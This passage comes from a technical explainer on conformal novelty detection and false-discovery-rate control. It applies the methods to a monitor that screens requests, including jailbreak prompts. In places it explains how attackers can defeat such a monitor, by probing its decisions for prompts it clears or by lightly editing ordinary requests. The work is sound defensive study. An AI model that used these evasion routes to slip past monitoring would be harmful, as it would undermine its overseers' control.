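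Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that an input can be highly probable and still atypical. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a real sequence will almost always contain some tails. The 2019 paper therefore proposes flagging inputs with either unusually high or unusually low probability. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the failure to errors in the models, and show that very small errors are enough. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 novel ones, and a model wrongly gives 1 percent of its probability to the novel images, divided equally among them. Each novel image then has a probability of 1 in a million, and each familiar image 0.99 in a million. The model generates familiar images 99 percent of the time, yet it assigns every novel image a higher probability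 than any familiar one. A close fit to familiar data therefore doesn't rule out this failure. The two-sided test might catch the digits, but it would still miss the pairs on the diagonal.

Classifiers have a similar weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that we should not expect a classifier trained only on familiar classes to identify novel inputs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may classify a picture of something else with high confidence, and a score based on confidence would then rate the picture as familiar.

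A monitor that never raises an alarm has an FDP of zero in every batch, so its FDR is zero, even though it misses every novelty.

A monitor that finds some novelties can still miss most of them. Suppose a batch contains 50 novelties, and the monitor flags ten of them and one familiar request. The FDP is 1/11, or 9 percent, even though the monitor missed 40 novelties. If it had flagged all 50 novelties and five familiar requests, the FDP would have been the same, 5/55.

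In simulations by Pournaderi, five conformal detectors screened batches of 200 inputs, each containing ten novelties, with an FDR target of 10 percent. No detector's FDR exceeded the target by more than sampling error. With 2,000 reference inputs, the weakest detector found 6 percent of the novelties and the strongest found 52 percent. With 400 reference inputs, the detectors found between 0.3 and 7 percent.

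### The probability that an unflagged request is novel

An operator may want to know how likely it is that a request is novel even though the monitor let it through. Let π₁ = 1 − π₀ be the share of requests that are novel, f the false-alarm rate and β the power. Novel requests that pass make up a share π₁(1 − β) of all traffic, and familiar requests that pass make up (1 − π₁)(1 − f). Therefore

P(novel | not flagged) = π₁(1 − β) / [π₁(1 − β) + (1 − π₁)(1 − f)].

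In the batch with ten true flags and one false one, 40 of the 989 unflagged requests are novel, or 4 percent. Before screening, the share was 5 percent, so passing the monitor is only weak evidence that a request is familiar. For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the formula gives:

| Share of novel requests | Power 0% | Power 20% | Power 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
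| 50% | 50.3% | 44.7% | 9.2% |

If novelties are rare, almost all unflagged requests are familiar even when the monitor has no power. An operator who checks a random sample of unflagged requests and finds no novelties may learn only that novelties are rare. With a random score, β equals f, and the probability that an unflagged request is novel is π₁. If β is lower than f, as it is when novelties look more ordinary than familiar requests, that probability is slightly higher than π₁.

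Conformal calibration limits only f, so the operator has to find π₁ and β in some other way. The p-values may not help. If requests are independent and novel ones have the same score distribution as familiar ones, a batch's p-values have the same distribution as they would if every request were familiar. Storey's estimate of the familiar share would then be close to 1, even if half the batch were novel.

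### What no detector can guarantee

Better detectors can catch more novelties, but several theorems limit what any detector can guarantee. Let p(x) be the density of familiar inputs and q(x) the density of novelties. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 shows that, among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one most likely to catch a novelty flags the inputs with the largest ratio q(x)/p(x). That test depends on q, which the operator does not know.

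Suppose familiar inputs are standard normal numbers and the permitted false-alarm rate is 5 percent. If novelties are normal with mean 2 and the same variance, the best test flags numbers above 1.645 and catches 64 percent of them. If the novelties instead have mean −2, the same test catches about 0.01 percent. A test that flags numbers above 1.96 or below −1.96 catches 52 percent in either case, but it never flags novelties close to zero.

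A detector can miss novelties even when it uses the exact distribution of familiar data. Zhang and colleagues generated familiar images with an existing image model, so they knew the exact density. A detector based on that density separated the familiar images from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.96. A detector based on a partly trained imitation of the model reached 0.98, because the imitation's errors happened to make the photographs look more unusual.

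El-Yaniv and Nisenson, in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, treat detection as a game. The detector knows the familiar distribution exactly, and an adversary who knows the detection rule chooses the novelties. If the rule flags familiar inputs with an average probability of at most α, it must flag at least one possible familiar input with probability at most α. The adversary can send that input every time, so no rule can guarantee a power above α. Flagging each input at random with probability α achieves this limit, so no rule has a better guarantee against an unrestricted adversary than one that ignores its input. A rule that makes no random choices guarantees zero power, because the adversary can send a familiar input that the rule never flags. The only inputs that a rule can always flag without raising false alarms are those that the familiar distribution never produces.

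Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for any score computed from one input at a time. Suppose a detector gives the same score to questions about refunds and questions about order tracking, and both are common in familiar traffic. If a new source sends the same mix of requests as familiar users but replaces every order-tracking question with a refund question, the distribution of requests changes but the distribution of scores doesn't. The detector's power therefore equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold. This works for any detector that gives the same score to different inputs often enough. It does not apply to tests of a whole batch, which could detect that the order-tracking questions are missing.

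This source may seem harmless, since each of its requests could have come from a familiar user. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a similar impossibility theorem and therefore narrows the definition of a novelty to an input outside the support of the familiar distribution, roughly the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. Under this definition, the refund questions and the adversary's repeated input are not novelties. But the detector has to learn the boundary of the support from a finite sample.

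In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the error of the best rule in a chosen class as the data grow. The same rate of improvement must hold for every permitted pair of familiar and novel distributions. If every pair is permitted, detection is not learnable for any class that offers more than one way to divide inputs into familiar and novel.

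Requiring the two supports not to overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if the class of rules meets three conditions:

- It has finite VC dimension, which is a limit on how flexibly its rules can divide inputs.
- For every input, it contains a rule that flags that input.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a single rule can accept as familiar.

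Fully connected neural networks of a fixed size typically meet these conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. With finitely many, a large enough network makes detection learnable. Digital inputs are finite in number, but this helps little in practice. A detector that accepted only inputs it had already seen would raise false alarms until it had seen nearly all familiar traffic. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also covers rules that rank inputs, and again finds that learning is impossible without restrictions on the distributions.

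Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic and relax the definition of learnability to let the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Even under this definition, disjoint supports for familiar and novel inputs do not guarantee learnability, whatever class of rules the detector uses. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a rule that is safe for all of them must reject too many familiar inputs. If a share π₁ of inputs is novel, every learning algorithm has an expected error of at least π₁(1 − π₁) for some pair. When 5 percent of requests are novel, this lower bound is 4.75 percent, just below the 5 percent error of a monitor that never flags anything.

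Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the class of rules has finite VC dimension and contains a perfect rule. Their counterexample is the class of rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. This class has a VC dimension of 1, but a learner cannot tell from familiar examples which number is the exception.

### Calibrating on known novelties

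One objection is that the operator could reverse the test. Suppose the operator has k known novelties, such as past jailbreak prompts, that the detector did not train on. The null hypothesis is now that a new request comes from the same source as these novelties, and the reversed p-value is

p′ = (1 + number of known novelties with scores at most as high as the new request's) / (k + 1).

A small p′ means the request looks too ordinary to be one of these novelties. The monitor clears requests with p′ ≤ α′ and flags the rest. By the same rank argument as before, it clears a new novelty with probability at most α′ if that novelty is exchangeable with the known ones. With 199 known jailbreak prompts and α′ = 0.05, the monitor clears only requests that score below the tenth-lowest-scoring known prompt. It misses at most 5 percent of new jailbreak prompts from the same source.

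The reversed test does not limit false alarms. These can be frequent at a threshold that catches most novelties, as they were for the SCOPE detector on bank queries. The operator can use both tests, flagging only requests with a small p and clearing only those with a small p′. This limits both errors, but some requests may qualify for neither, and nothing limits how many of these a reviewer will have to check. The operator also needs a rule for requests that qualify for both.

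Applying BH to the reversed p-values limits a different quantity, the expected share of cleared requests that are novel. If every novelty in the batch is exchangeable with the known ones, this expected share is at most π₁α′. The proof is the same as before, with familiar and novel inputs swapped.

The condition on the novelties is hard to satisfy. If only 80 percent of future novelties resemble the known ones, the reversed test at α′ = 0.05 limits the overall miss rate only to 24 percent (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%), because it may clear every novelty of a new kind. Attackers can also use the monitor's decisions to find prompts that it clears. Those prompts are not exchangeable with the old ones, and collecting more old prompts does not fix this.

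Training on labelled examples of both classes has the same limitation. *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification* (2005) describes classifiers that minimise one error rate while keeping the other below a chosen level. The operator doesn't need to know either distribution, but the error rates apply to the distributions that supplied the labelled examples.

### Restricting the possible novelties

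A second objection, which is correct, is that the impossibility results allow novelties that are absurdly hard to detect, and that milder assumptions permit real guarantees. In the example with normally distributed numbers, an operator who knows that novelties have a mean of at least 2 and the same variance as familiar inputs can guarantee a power of at least 64 percent.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove more general results of this kind. If every novelty lies more than a known distance τ from the familiar support, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It then never misses a novelty, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the training data grow. If the familiar support also has a known maximum size, the operator can calculate in advance how much data is enough. Without a minimum distance, detection is still learnable if the supports are separate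 and either distribution has a sufficiently smooth density, with known limits on how fast it can change.

The assumption has to concern individual inputs, because a large difference between the two distributions may not be enough. El-Yaniv and Nisenson require the novelty distribution to have a minimum Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the familiar one. This can improve the guaranteed power, but not if the familiar distribution is spread evenly over its inputs. Suppose familiar traffic consists of 1,000 equally common requests. A source that repeatedly sends one of these requests has the largest possible divergence from familiar traffic, yet each request it sends is ordinary, so the best guaranteed power is still α.

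Assumptions about distance or smoothness may be reasonable for many natural novelties. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed on benchmarks partly because the familiar and novel datasets happen to satisfy such assumptions. But familiar data cannot confirm them. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that photographs of house numbers lie outside the support of a collection of animal and vehicle pictures, but they acknowledge that nobody can test this. For the request monitor, an attacker can also violate the assumption deliberately. A lightly edited copy of an ordinary request may lie within τ of a training example, in which case the detector will accept it.

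## What determines how many novelties are found

A guarantee based on familiar data alone cannot ensure that a monitor catches novelties. The number of novelties BH finds depends on the score, the size of the calibration set, how common and distinctive the novelties are, and how strict a guarantee the operator wants.

### The best possible score

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for a given false-alarm rate is q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of familiar inputs and q is the density of novelties, averaged over those in the batch. Marandon and colleagues prove that this ratio also gives the most power at a given marginal FDR among all rules that flag inputs scoring above a fixed threshold. The marginal FDR is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of flags, and it is close to the FDR when there are many flags. Any increasing function of the ratio, such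 as the probability that x is novel, π₁q(x)/(π₀p(x) + π₁q(x)), works equally well because it ranks the inputs in the same order.

The result follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A rule with false-alarm rate f and power β has

marginal FDR = π₀f / (π₀f + π₁β).

For any rule whose marginal FDR is at most α, the ratio rule with the same f has at least as much power, so its marginal FDR is no higher. If its marginal FDR is below α, the operator can lower the threshold on the ratio until the marginal FDR reaches α. Lowering the threshold only adds flags, so the power cannot fall.

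A one-class detector trains only on familiar inputs, so it can at best learn their density p and flag inputs where p is low. Ranking inputs this way is optimal if novelties are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs, because their density q is then constant. It can be far from optimal if novelties differ from familiar inputs in one particular way.

Suppose each input has 20 independent features, all standard normal for familiar inputs, and novelties have one particular feature raised by 3. The best score is the value of that feature, which catches 75 percent of novelties at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A one-class detector using the exact familiar distribution p scores each input by the sum of its 20 squared features. At the same false-alarm rate, it catches about 16 percent, because random variation in the other 19 features hides the change.

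Marandon and colleagues found a similar gap with handwritten digits, treating 4s as familiar and 9s as novel. Each test set had 1,000 images, a tenth of them 9s, and the FDR target was 10 percent. A one-class detector found 3 percent of the 9s, while a two-class detector that also learned from the unlabelled test images found 93 percent. Both used convolutional networks, so most of the gain probably came from training on images that included novelties.

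### The smallest group that BH can flag

A perfect score is not enough if the calibration set is too small. No conformal p-value is below 1/(n + 1), and BH can flag k inputs only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. BH therefore flags nothing unless it can flag at least

k = m / (α(n + 1))

inputs together, rounded up to a whole number.

For the monitor, with n = 999, m = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this minimum is ten. If a batch contains nine novelties that each score above all 999 calibration requests, they all have p = 0.001, but the cut-off for nine flags is 0.0009, so BH can't flag them on their own. With ten such novelties, the cut-off is 0.001 and BH flags them all.

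The group of ten can include familiar requests. With nine unmistakable novelties, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the 991 familiar requests also outscores the whole calibration set, and BH then flags the novelties along with any such familiar requests. With five novelties, BH needs five such familiar requests, and the chance falls to about 3 percent. With one novelty, it needs nine, and the chance is about 0.2 percent. Improving the detector would not change these figures, because the novelties already have the smallest possible p-value.

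A larger calibration set lowers the minimum. For a batch of 1,000, it is:

| Calibration inputs | Minimum at α = 0.1 | Minimum at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 999 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,999 | 5 | 50 |
| 4,999 | 2 | 20 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 10 |

To flag a single novelty on its own at α = 0.1, the monitor needs at least 9,999 calibration requests.

The operator could instead split the batch into ten batches of 100, where BH can flag a single request with p = 0.001. But each batch of only familiar requests would have a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If the original batch held one unmistakable novelty, the other nine small batches would produce at least 0.9 false alarms on average, so the novelty would typically make up only about half of the flags.

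Another option is to add randomness to the p-values. In *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, Deng and Fu (2026) study a version that, when there are no ties, uses the p-value (A + U)/(n + 1), where A is the number of higher calibration scores and U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each input. A request that outscores all 999 calibration requests then gets a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.001. One time in ten, it falls below 0.0001, which is low enough for BH to flag the request even if it flags no others. Deng and Fu prove that BH still keeps the FDR at or below π₀α. However, the flag depends on luck, so two equally extreme requests can get different decisions. Deng and Fu also show that giving the smallest random numbers to the highest-scoring requests can make the p-values invalid. They conclude that randomisation does not generally replace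 a larger calibration set, because it adds no information to the calibration scores.

### How large the calibration set should be

*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) compares conformal BH with an ideal version that uses the exact distribution of familiar scores. In general, conformal BH needs about m/α calibration inputs to come close to the ideal version's power. If the ideal version would almost always find at least k novelties, about m/(αk) are enough. For the monitor at α = 0.1, this means about 10,000 calibration requests in general, but only about 200 if the ideal version would almost always find at least 50 novelties. The theory gives these numbers only up to a constant factor, but the paper's simulations suggest that the factor is close to 1. In simulations where novelties were plentiful and easy to detect, 5 or 10 calibration inputs were enough, regardless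 of the batch size.

Mary and Roquain also prove that other procedures cannot avoid this dependence on sample size. For a fixed α and score, if n is well below m, no procedure that controls the FDR using only the familiar sample and the test data can match the ideal version's power in every case.

Marandon and colleagues recommend a calibration set as large as the batch when there is enough familiar data. The smallest group of inputs that can be flagged is then about 1/α for any batch size, or ten inputs at α = 0.1. This works well if the operator expects at least that many detectable novelties per batch. If there may be only one or two, Marandon and colleagues' more cautious rule is to use more than m/α calibration inputs, where m is the batch size.

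### How common and how distinctive the novelties are

BH uses a looser cut-off when it can flag more inputs, so novelties make one another easier to find. Suppose familiar scores are standard normal, and novel scores have the same variance but a higher mean. With very large batches and calibration sets, BH at α = 0.1 finds these shares of the novelties:

| Share of inputs that are novel | Mean 2 | Mean 3 | Mean 4 |
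|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 36% | 81% |
| 5% | 11% | 62% | 92% |
| 30% | 41% | 86% | 98% |

In every row, a fixed cut-off of p ≤ 0.01 would catch 75 percent of the novelties with mean 3. BH catches a smaller share when novelties are rare, because it flags few points and has to keep false alarms below a tenth of them.

The figures also give operators a reason not to rely on a benchmark in which half the inputs are novel. The same detector can find far fewer novelties in real traffic, where they may make up 1 percent or less of inputs.

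### Dividing familiar data between training and calibration

Familiar inputs used for training improve the score, and those held out for calibration lower the minimum group. The simulations by Pournaderi, with ten novelties in each batch of 200, help to separate the two effects. Each input had 20 correlated features. Half of the novelties had a shift in one feature and the other half in all 20. The conformal detectors used half of the reference data for fitting and half for calibration. At α = 0.1, the methods found these shares of the novelties:

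| Method | 400 reference inputs | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, nearest-neighbour distance | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Conformal, Mahalanobis distance | 4% | 18% | 34% |
| Conformal, random forest trained with test inputs | 0.3% | 11% | 22% |
| Mahalanobis distance, simulated calibration | 34% | 34% | 37% |

The second and fourth rows use the same score, the distance from the mean adjusted for correlations between features. The method in the fourth row fits a normal distribution to all the reference data and calibrates against inputs simulated from that distribution, so it does not need to hold any data out. With 400 reference inputs, it found 34 percent of the novelties, compared with 4 percent for the conformal method in the second row. The conformal method had only 200 calibration inputs, so BH had to flag either at least ten inputs or none, and there were only ten novelties.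 The minimum fell to four with 500 calibration inputs and to two with 1,000.

Poor training probably explains little of this gap. With 1,000 reference inputs, the conformal version fitted its score to 500 of them and found only 18 percent of the novelties, while the simulated version found 34 percent with only 400 inputs. A weakness of simulated calibration is that it depends on the normal model being right, and Pournaderi generated the data from such a model. A more elaborate test based on the same model, which combines evidence from many orderings of the features, found between 64 and 67 percent.

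The random forest did worse than both conformal distance scores, the reverse of the result on the digits. Only ten of the 200 test inputs were novel, so the forest had little to learn from. Marandon and colleagues warn that one-class detectors can outperform two-class ones when novelties are too rare.

An operator can first choose k, the smallest number of novelties that the monitor must be able to flag together. The calibration set then needs at least m/(αk) − 1 inputs, and the rest can go to training. With m = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the monitor needs 1,999 calibration requests to flag five novelties together. This is a minimum because novelties that do not outscore the whole calibration set have larger p-values and can be flagged only in a larger group. Marandon and colleagues used 1,000 inputs for calibration and 4,000 for training in their experiments on real data.

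### The price of stricter guarantees

A stricter guarantee either raises the p-values or lowers the cut-offs, so BH needs a larger group. With about 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 0.1, the minimum is:

| Guarantee | Procedure | Minimum group |
|---|---|---|
| FDR, on average over calibration sets | BH | 10 |
| FDR, for at least 90% of calibration sets | BH with Simes-adjusted p-values | 46 |
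| FDR, under any dependence | Benjamini–Yekutieli | 75 |
| Family-wise error rate | Bonferroni | Never flags |

If a batch contained 50 unmistakable novelties, the first two procedures would flag them all and the other two would flag nothing. When the novelties are weaker, adjusting the p-values can also remove most of the power, as it did on the Digits data.

Pournaderi measured how many fewer novelties are found in similar simulated screens when the method allows any dependence. A variant of BH that does so by using e-values (non-negative statistics with an expected value of at most 1 for familiar inputs) found at most 9 percent of the novelties. Converting the same statistic to p-values by simulation and applying ordinary BH raised this to 58 percent with 160 reference inputs. The FDR stayed close to its target, but Pournaderi did not prove that these p-values have the positive dependence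 that BH requires.

### Counting novelties without identifying them

As with Fisher's test, many slightly unusual requests can together show that a batch contains novelties even when BH cannot flag any of them. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2024), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, use this evidence to put a lower bound on the number of novelties. Their method, ACODE, relies on closed testing, which for a 90 percent bound works as follows:

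1. For every subset of the batch, test the hypothesis that all its members are familiar, allowing a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it.
2. Find the largest subset for which the test does not reject this hypothesis.
3. Report the number of inputs outside that subset as the lower bound.

The bound is valid because one of the subsets contains exactly the familiar inputs. The test wrongly rejects that subset with probability at most 10 percent. If the test does not reject it, the largest unrejected subset is at least as big as the set of familiar inputs, so the number of inputs left outside cannot exceed the true number of novelties. The proof depends only on this one test being right, so the number of subsets does not weaken the guarantee.

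The same tests give bounds for any part of the batch, such as the 100 highest-scoring requests. The bound for a part is the smallest number of its members that fall outside an unrejected subset. All these bounds hold simultaneously with probability 90 percent, so the operator can choose which part to examine after seeing the data.

A batch of 1,000 has too many subsets to test them all, but several tests have shortcuts. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, for instance, rejects a subset if its average p-value is too low. Among subsets of a given size, the one with the largest p-values is the hardest to reject, so the operator needs to test only that subset for each size.

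Suppose 200 of the monitor's 1,000 requests are novel, and each has a 70 percent chance of outscoring a random familiar request. If the scores are normal with equal variances, BH at α = 0.1 will almost never find any of the novel requests. A test on the average p-value can still detect that some are present. The average is about 0.5 for familiar requests and 0.3 for novel ones, so it is about 0.46 for a typical batch. This is below the test's critical value of about 0.483, so the test rejects the hypothesis that every request is familiar. Removing the smallest p-values one at a time raises the average, and after about 50 removals the test no longer rejects. The operator can then be 90 percent confident that the batch contains at least about 50 novelties. About half of the removed requests are familiar, so they can't serve as a list of those novelties.

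The number of novelties found depends on the choice of test. Simes' test uses the same cut-offs as BH, so with the same p-values it detects novelties exactly when BH flags at least one input. Its bound is never larger than the number of inputs that BH flags, so it can't overcome the resolution limit. Fisher's test, corrected for the shared calibration set, and the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test can combine many weak signals. ACODE chooses a detector and a test automatically, using extra familiar data for tuning. When choosing, it uses the calibration and test inputs only as one unlabelled pool, so the choice does not invalidate the bound.

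Magnani and colleagues tried ACODE on data from the 2020 LHC Olympics, a contest to find unusual particle collisions in data for the Large Hadron Collider. They used 1,000 calibration events and test sets of 10,000 events, with varying numbers of signal events among the ordinary background. At α = 0.1, BH needs to flag at least 100 events together. The results for 90 percent bounds were:

| Signal events | ACODE: median bound | ACODE: test sets with a detection | Simes: median bound | Simes: test sets with a detection |
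|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 0 | 18% | 0 | 0% |
| 500 | 147 | 79% | 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 684 | 98% | 4 | 52% |
| 1,500 | 1,164 | 100% | 281 | 95% |

With 500 signal events, ACODE usually detected the presence of signal, while Simes' test, and therefore BH on the same p-values, almost never did. With 200, ACODE also failed in most test sets. A lower bound of zero is therefore not evidence that a test set contains no novelties.

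Collective tests can detect some novelties that look ordinary individually. Magnani and colleagues simulated an adversary that drew three familiar inputs at a time and kept the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. Each input was unremarkable, but as a group their scores varied too little. The standard tests missed this, whereas a test that estimated the distribution of the novelties' scores had high power. Such detection works only if the adversary sends enough of these inputs to change the overall distribution.

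An operator who expects a few novelties in every batch may care only about an unusual increase. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* provides tests for whether the share of novelties exceeds a chosen limit. One version counts the p-values above a threshold and rejects the hypothesis that the share is within the limit if the count is too low. The paper applies these tests to outside suppliers of training data and uses BH to choose which to exclude, controlling the expected share of mistaken exclusions.

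## Learning the score from test inputs or known novelties

A one-class detector is trained without examples of novelties, so it cannot learn which features distinguish them. A detector can learn those features from the test batch, which contains the novelties the operator wants to find, or from labelled novelties collected in the past. The p-values remain valid only if this learning treats calibration and test inputs alike.

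### When learning from the test batch is safe

Under the earlier condition of Marandon and colleagues, a score may use the pool of calibration and test inputs as long as reordering the pool does not change the score function.

To see why, suppose we swap a calibration input with a familiar test input. By exchangeability, the swapped data are as likely as the original data. The pool still has the same members, so training produces the same score function. Each input therefore keeps its score, and the two scores trade places in the list, which makes the new list as likely as the old one. Any reordering of the familiar inputs in the pool is a series of such swaps, so their scores are exchangeable given the scores of the novelties. The earlier proofs of positive dependence and of FDR ≤ π₀α require only this exchangeability and the absence of ties.

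Even a score as simple as a number's distance from the mean of the calibration set can break the rule. With one calibration input, that input is the mean and scores 0, so every new familiar input scores higher. With n independent calibration inputs of variance 1, a calibration input's difference from the mean has variance 1 − 1/n, while a new familiar input's has variance 1 + 1/n. New familiar inputs therefore look slightly too unusual. Measuring distance from the mean of the whole pool, or of separate training inputs, removes the bias.

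### BONuS, the forerunner

*BONuS* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021), short for "bag of null statistics", developed this kind of learning for problems where the analyst knows the null distribution. The analyst draws synthetic observations from that distribution, shuffles them into the real data and fits a model to the mixture without knowing which observations are real. A bad model can reduce power, but the FDR stays within its target.

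In one simulation, 500 of 10,000 observations had means that varied along a single unknown direction in ten dimensions. Summing the ten squared coordinates gave a weak test. A test that used the true direction did far better, and BONuS nearly matched it by estimating the direction from the pooled data.

BONuS can also refit its score several times. The analyst chooses a region of extreme values, learns which observations outside it are synthetic, refits the score and shrinks the region. The analyst repeats this until the estimated share of false flags inside the region falls to α. Each refit uses the identities of only those observations that the analyst can no longer flag. If the analyst fits the score once, BONuS is the same as BH on conformal p-values, with the synthetic observations as the calibration set.

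### AdaDetect

Operators rarely know the distribution of familiar inputs. In their method, AdaDetect, Marandon and colleagues replace the synthetic observations with held-out familiar inputs and use an ordinary classifier to learn the score:

1. Split the familiar inputs into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a classifier to separate the training set from the pool of calibration and test inputs.
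3. Score each input in the pool by the classifier's estimated probability that it belongs to the pool.
4. Compute conformal p-values from these scores and apply BH.

Novelties occur only in the pool, so the classifier must learn what they look like to separate the two groups. It never learns which members of the pool are calibration inputs, because every member of the pool has the same label.

Most of the pool is familiar, which may seem to spoil the training. Let p and q be the densities of familiar inputs and novelties, as before, and γ the share of the pool that is novel. The density of the pool divided by that of the training set is

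[(1 − γ)p(x) + γq(x)] / p(x) = 1 − γ + γ · q(x)/p(x).

This increases with q(x)/p(x), the optimal score, so the familiar inputs in the pool do not change the ideal ranking. Suppose there are 4,000 training inputs, 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, and 100 of the test inputs are novel, so γ = 100/2,000 = 5 percent. An ideal classifier gives a probability of 0.33 to an input that is equally common among familiar inputs and novelties, 0.42 to one that is 10 times as common among novelties, and 0.49 to one that is 20 times as common. It does not matter that all three are below one half, because BH uses only their order.

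The training method must therefore preserve the order. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, leads to these probabilities. Training with the hinge loss of support vector machines only tries to put each input on the correct side of a boundary, and in this example it would put all three on the same side. Marandon and colleagues consider the hinge loss undesirable for this reason, although a support vector machine did well in some of their experiments.

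With finite data, dilution does reduce power, because small differences in probability are hard to estimate. For one version of AdaDetect, Marandon and colleagues bound the loss of power by a quantity proportional to

(1/γ) · √(V/N),

apart from a small term for the confidence level. Here V is the VC dimension of the classifier and N is the size of the training or calibration set, whichever is smaller. Halving the share of novelties in the pool doubles this bound, and offsetting that takes four times as much data. A larger calibration set also dilutes the novelties further. With the 9,999 calibration requests that the monitor needs to flag a single novelty on its own, 50 novelties would make up less than 0.5 percent of the pool.

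### Results on images, tables and stars

Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect with 4,000 training inputs, 1,000 calibration inputs and batches of 1,000, a tenth of them novel. The FDR target was 0.1. The table gives average FDR and power over 100 runs:

| Dataset | One-class isolation forest: FDR / power | AdaDetect, random forest: FDR / power | AdaDetect, support vector machine: FDR / power |
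|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.10 / 0.45 | 0.08 / 0.99 | 0.08 / 0.85 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.09 / 0.39 | 0.09 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.68 |
| Network intrusions | 0.08 / 0.56 | 0.08 / 0.99 | 0.07 / 0.66 |
| Mammography | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.07 / 0.43 |
| Musk | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.52 |

Learning from the batch raised power on every dataset, but the best classifier varied from one dataset to another. The random forest was nearly perfect on the shuttle data and almost useless on the digits. The convolutional network found 93 percent of the novel digits, with an FDR of 0.09.

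The astronomy experiment used brightness measurements in several colour bands from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Ordinary stars served as the familiar class and variable stars as the novelties, and the two groups overlapped. Each batch contained 50 stars of each kind, so a 5 percent target guaranteed an FDR of at most 2.5 percent. AdaDetect stayed within that limit. AdaDetect with a random forest had the most power, well above that of a score based on distance from the mean of the familiar stars. A method that estimated each star's local FDR found nothing.

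These conditions favoured AdaDetect because novelties made up 10 or 50 percent of each batch. When novelties are much rarer, a one-class score can do better, as it did in Pournaderi's simulations.

### Integrative p-values

Known novelties, such as confirmed fraud in a bank's records or rare tumours in a hospital's scans, can be used to learn the score. The simplest way is to train a classifier on them and some familiar inputs, then calibrate its score on other familiar inputs. This gives valid p-values, but the classifier may perform poorly if familiar examples greatly outnumber the novel ones.

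Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, instead compare each new input with both groups:

1. Split the familiar inputs into a training set and n calibration inputs, and the labelled novelties into a training set and k calibration novelties.
2. Train one detector on the familiar training inputs and another on the training novelties. Each gives high scores to inputs unlike its own training data.
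3. For the new input and each familiar calibration input, let u₀ be the share of these n + 1 inputs that score at least as high on the first detector.
4. For the same n + 1 inputs, rank the second detector's score among the scores of the calibration novelties. This gives u₁, which is small if the input looks unlike known novelties.
5. Compute r = u₀/u₁ for all n + 1 inputs. The integrative p-value is one plus the number of calibration inputs whose r is at most that of the new input, divided by n + 1.

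The ratio r is small for an input that looks unfamiliar and resembles known novelties. It can exceed 1, so it is not itself a p-value. The final ranking converts it to a p-value, because the procedure treats the new input and the familiar calibration inputs identically. This conversion requires no assumption about the labelled novelties.

FDR control is harder because the value of u₀ depends on which test input joins the calibration set, so each test input has a slightly different score function. Liang and colleagues could not show that the p-values are positively dependent. They therefore use conditional calibration, which Wu and colleagues later applied to localized p-values. This procedure gives each test input its own cut-off and then randomly prunes the flags. Pruning is necessary only if fewer inputs qualify than were assumed in setting one of the cut-offs, because each false alarm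 would then make up a larger share of the list. The procedure keeps the FDR at or below π₀α. In simulations with batches of ten, plain BH also kept the FDR within its target and had the most power, though conditional calibration often had nearly as much.

One experiment used 50,000 animal pictures, with hamsters and guinea pigs as familiar and eight other species as novel. One-class detectors did better than two-class classifiers when there were few labelled novelties, but worse when the groups were more balanced. Integrative p-values had fairly high power in both cases and sometimes beat the best detector of either type, but on two medical datasets the best two-class classifier had more power than they did.

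### When future novelties differ from the labelled ones

Outdated labels can make a monitor miss new kinds of novelty, but they do not affect the limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor is calibrated on 999 familiar requests and 199 past jailbreak prompts. About 50 of the familiar requests resemble jailbreaks and have u₁ = 0.5, while the rest have the smallest possible value, 0.005. Among familiar requests, u₀ is unrelated to u₁.

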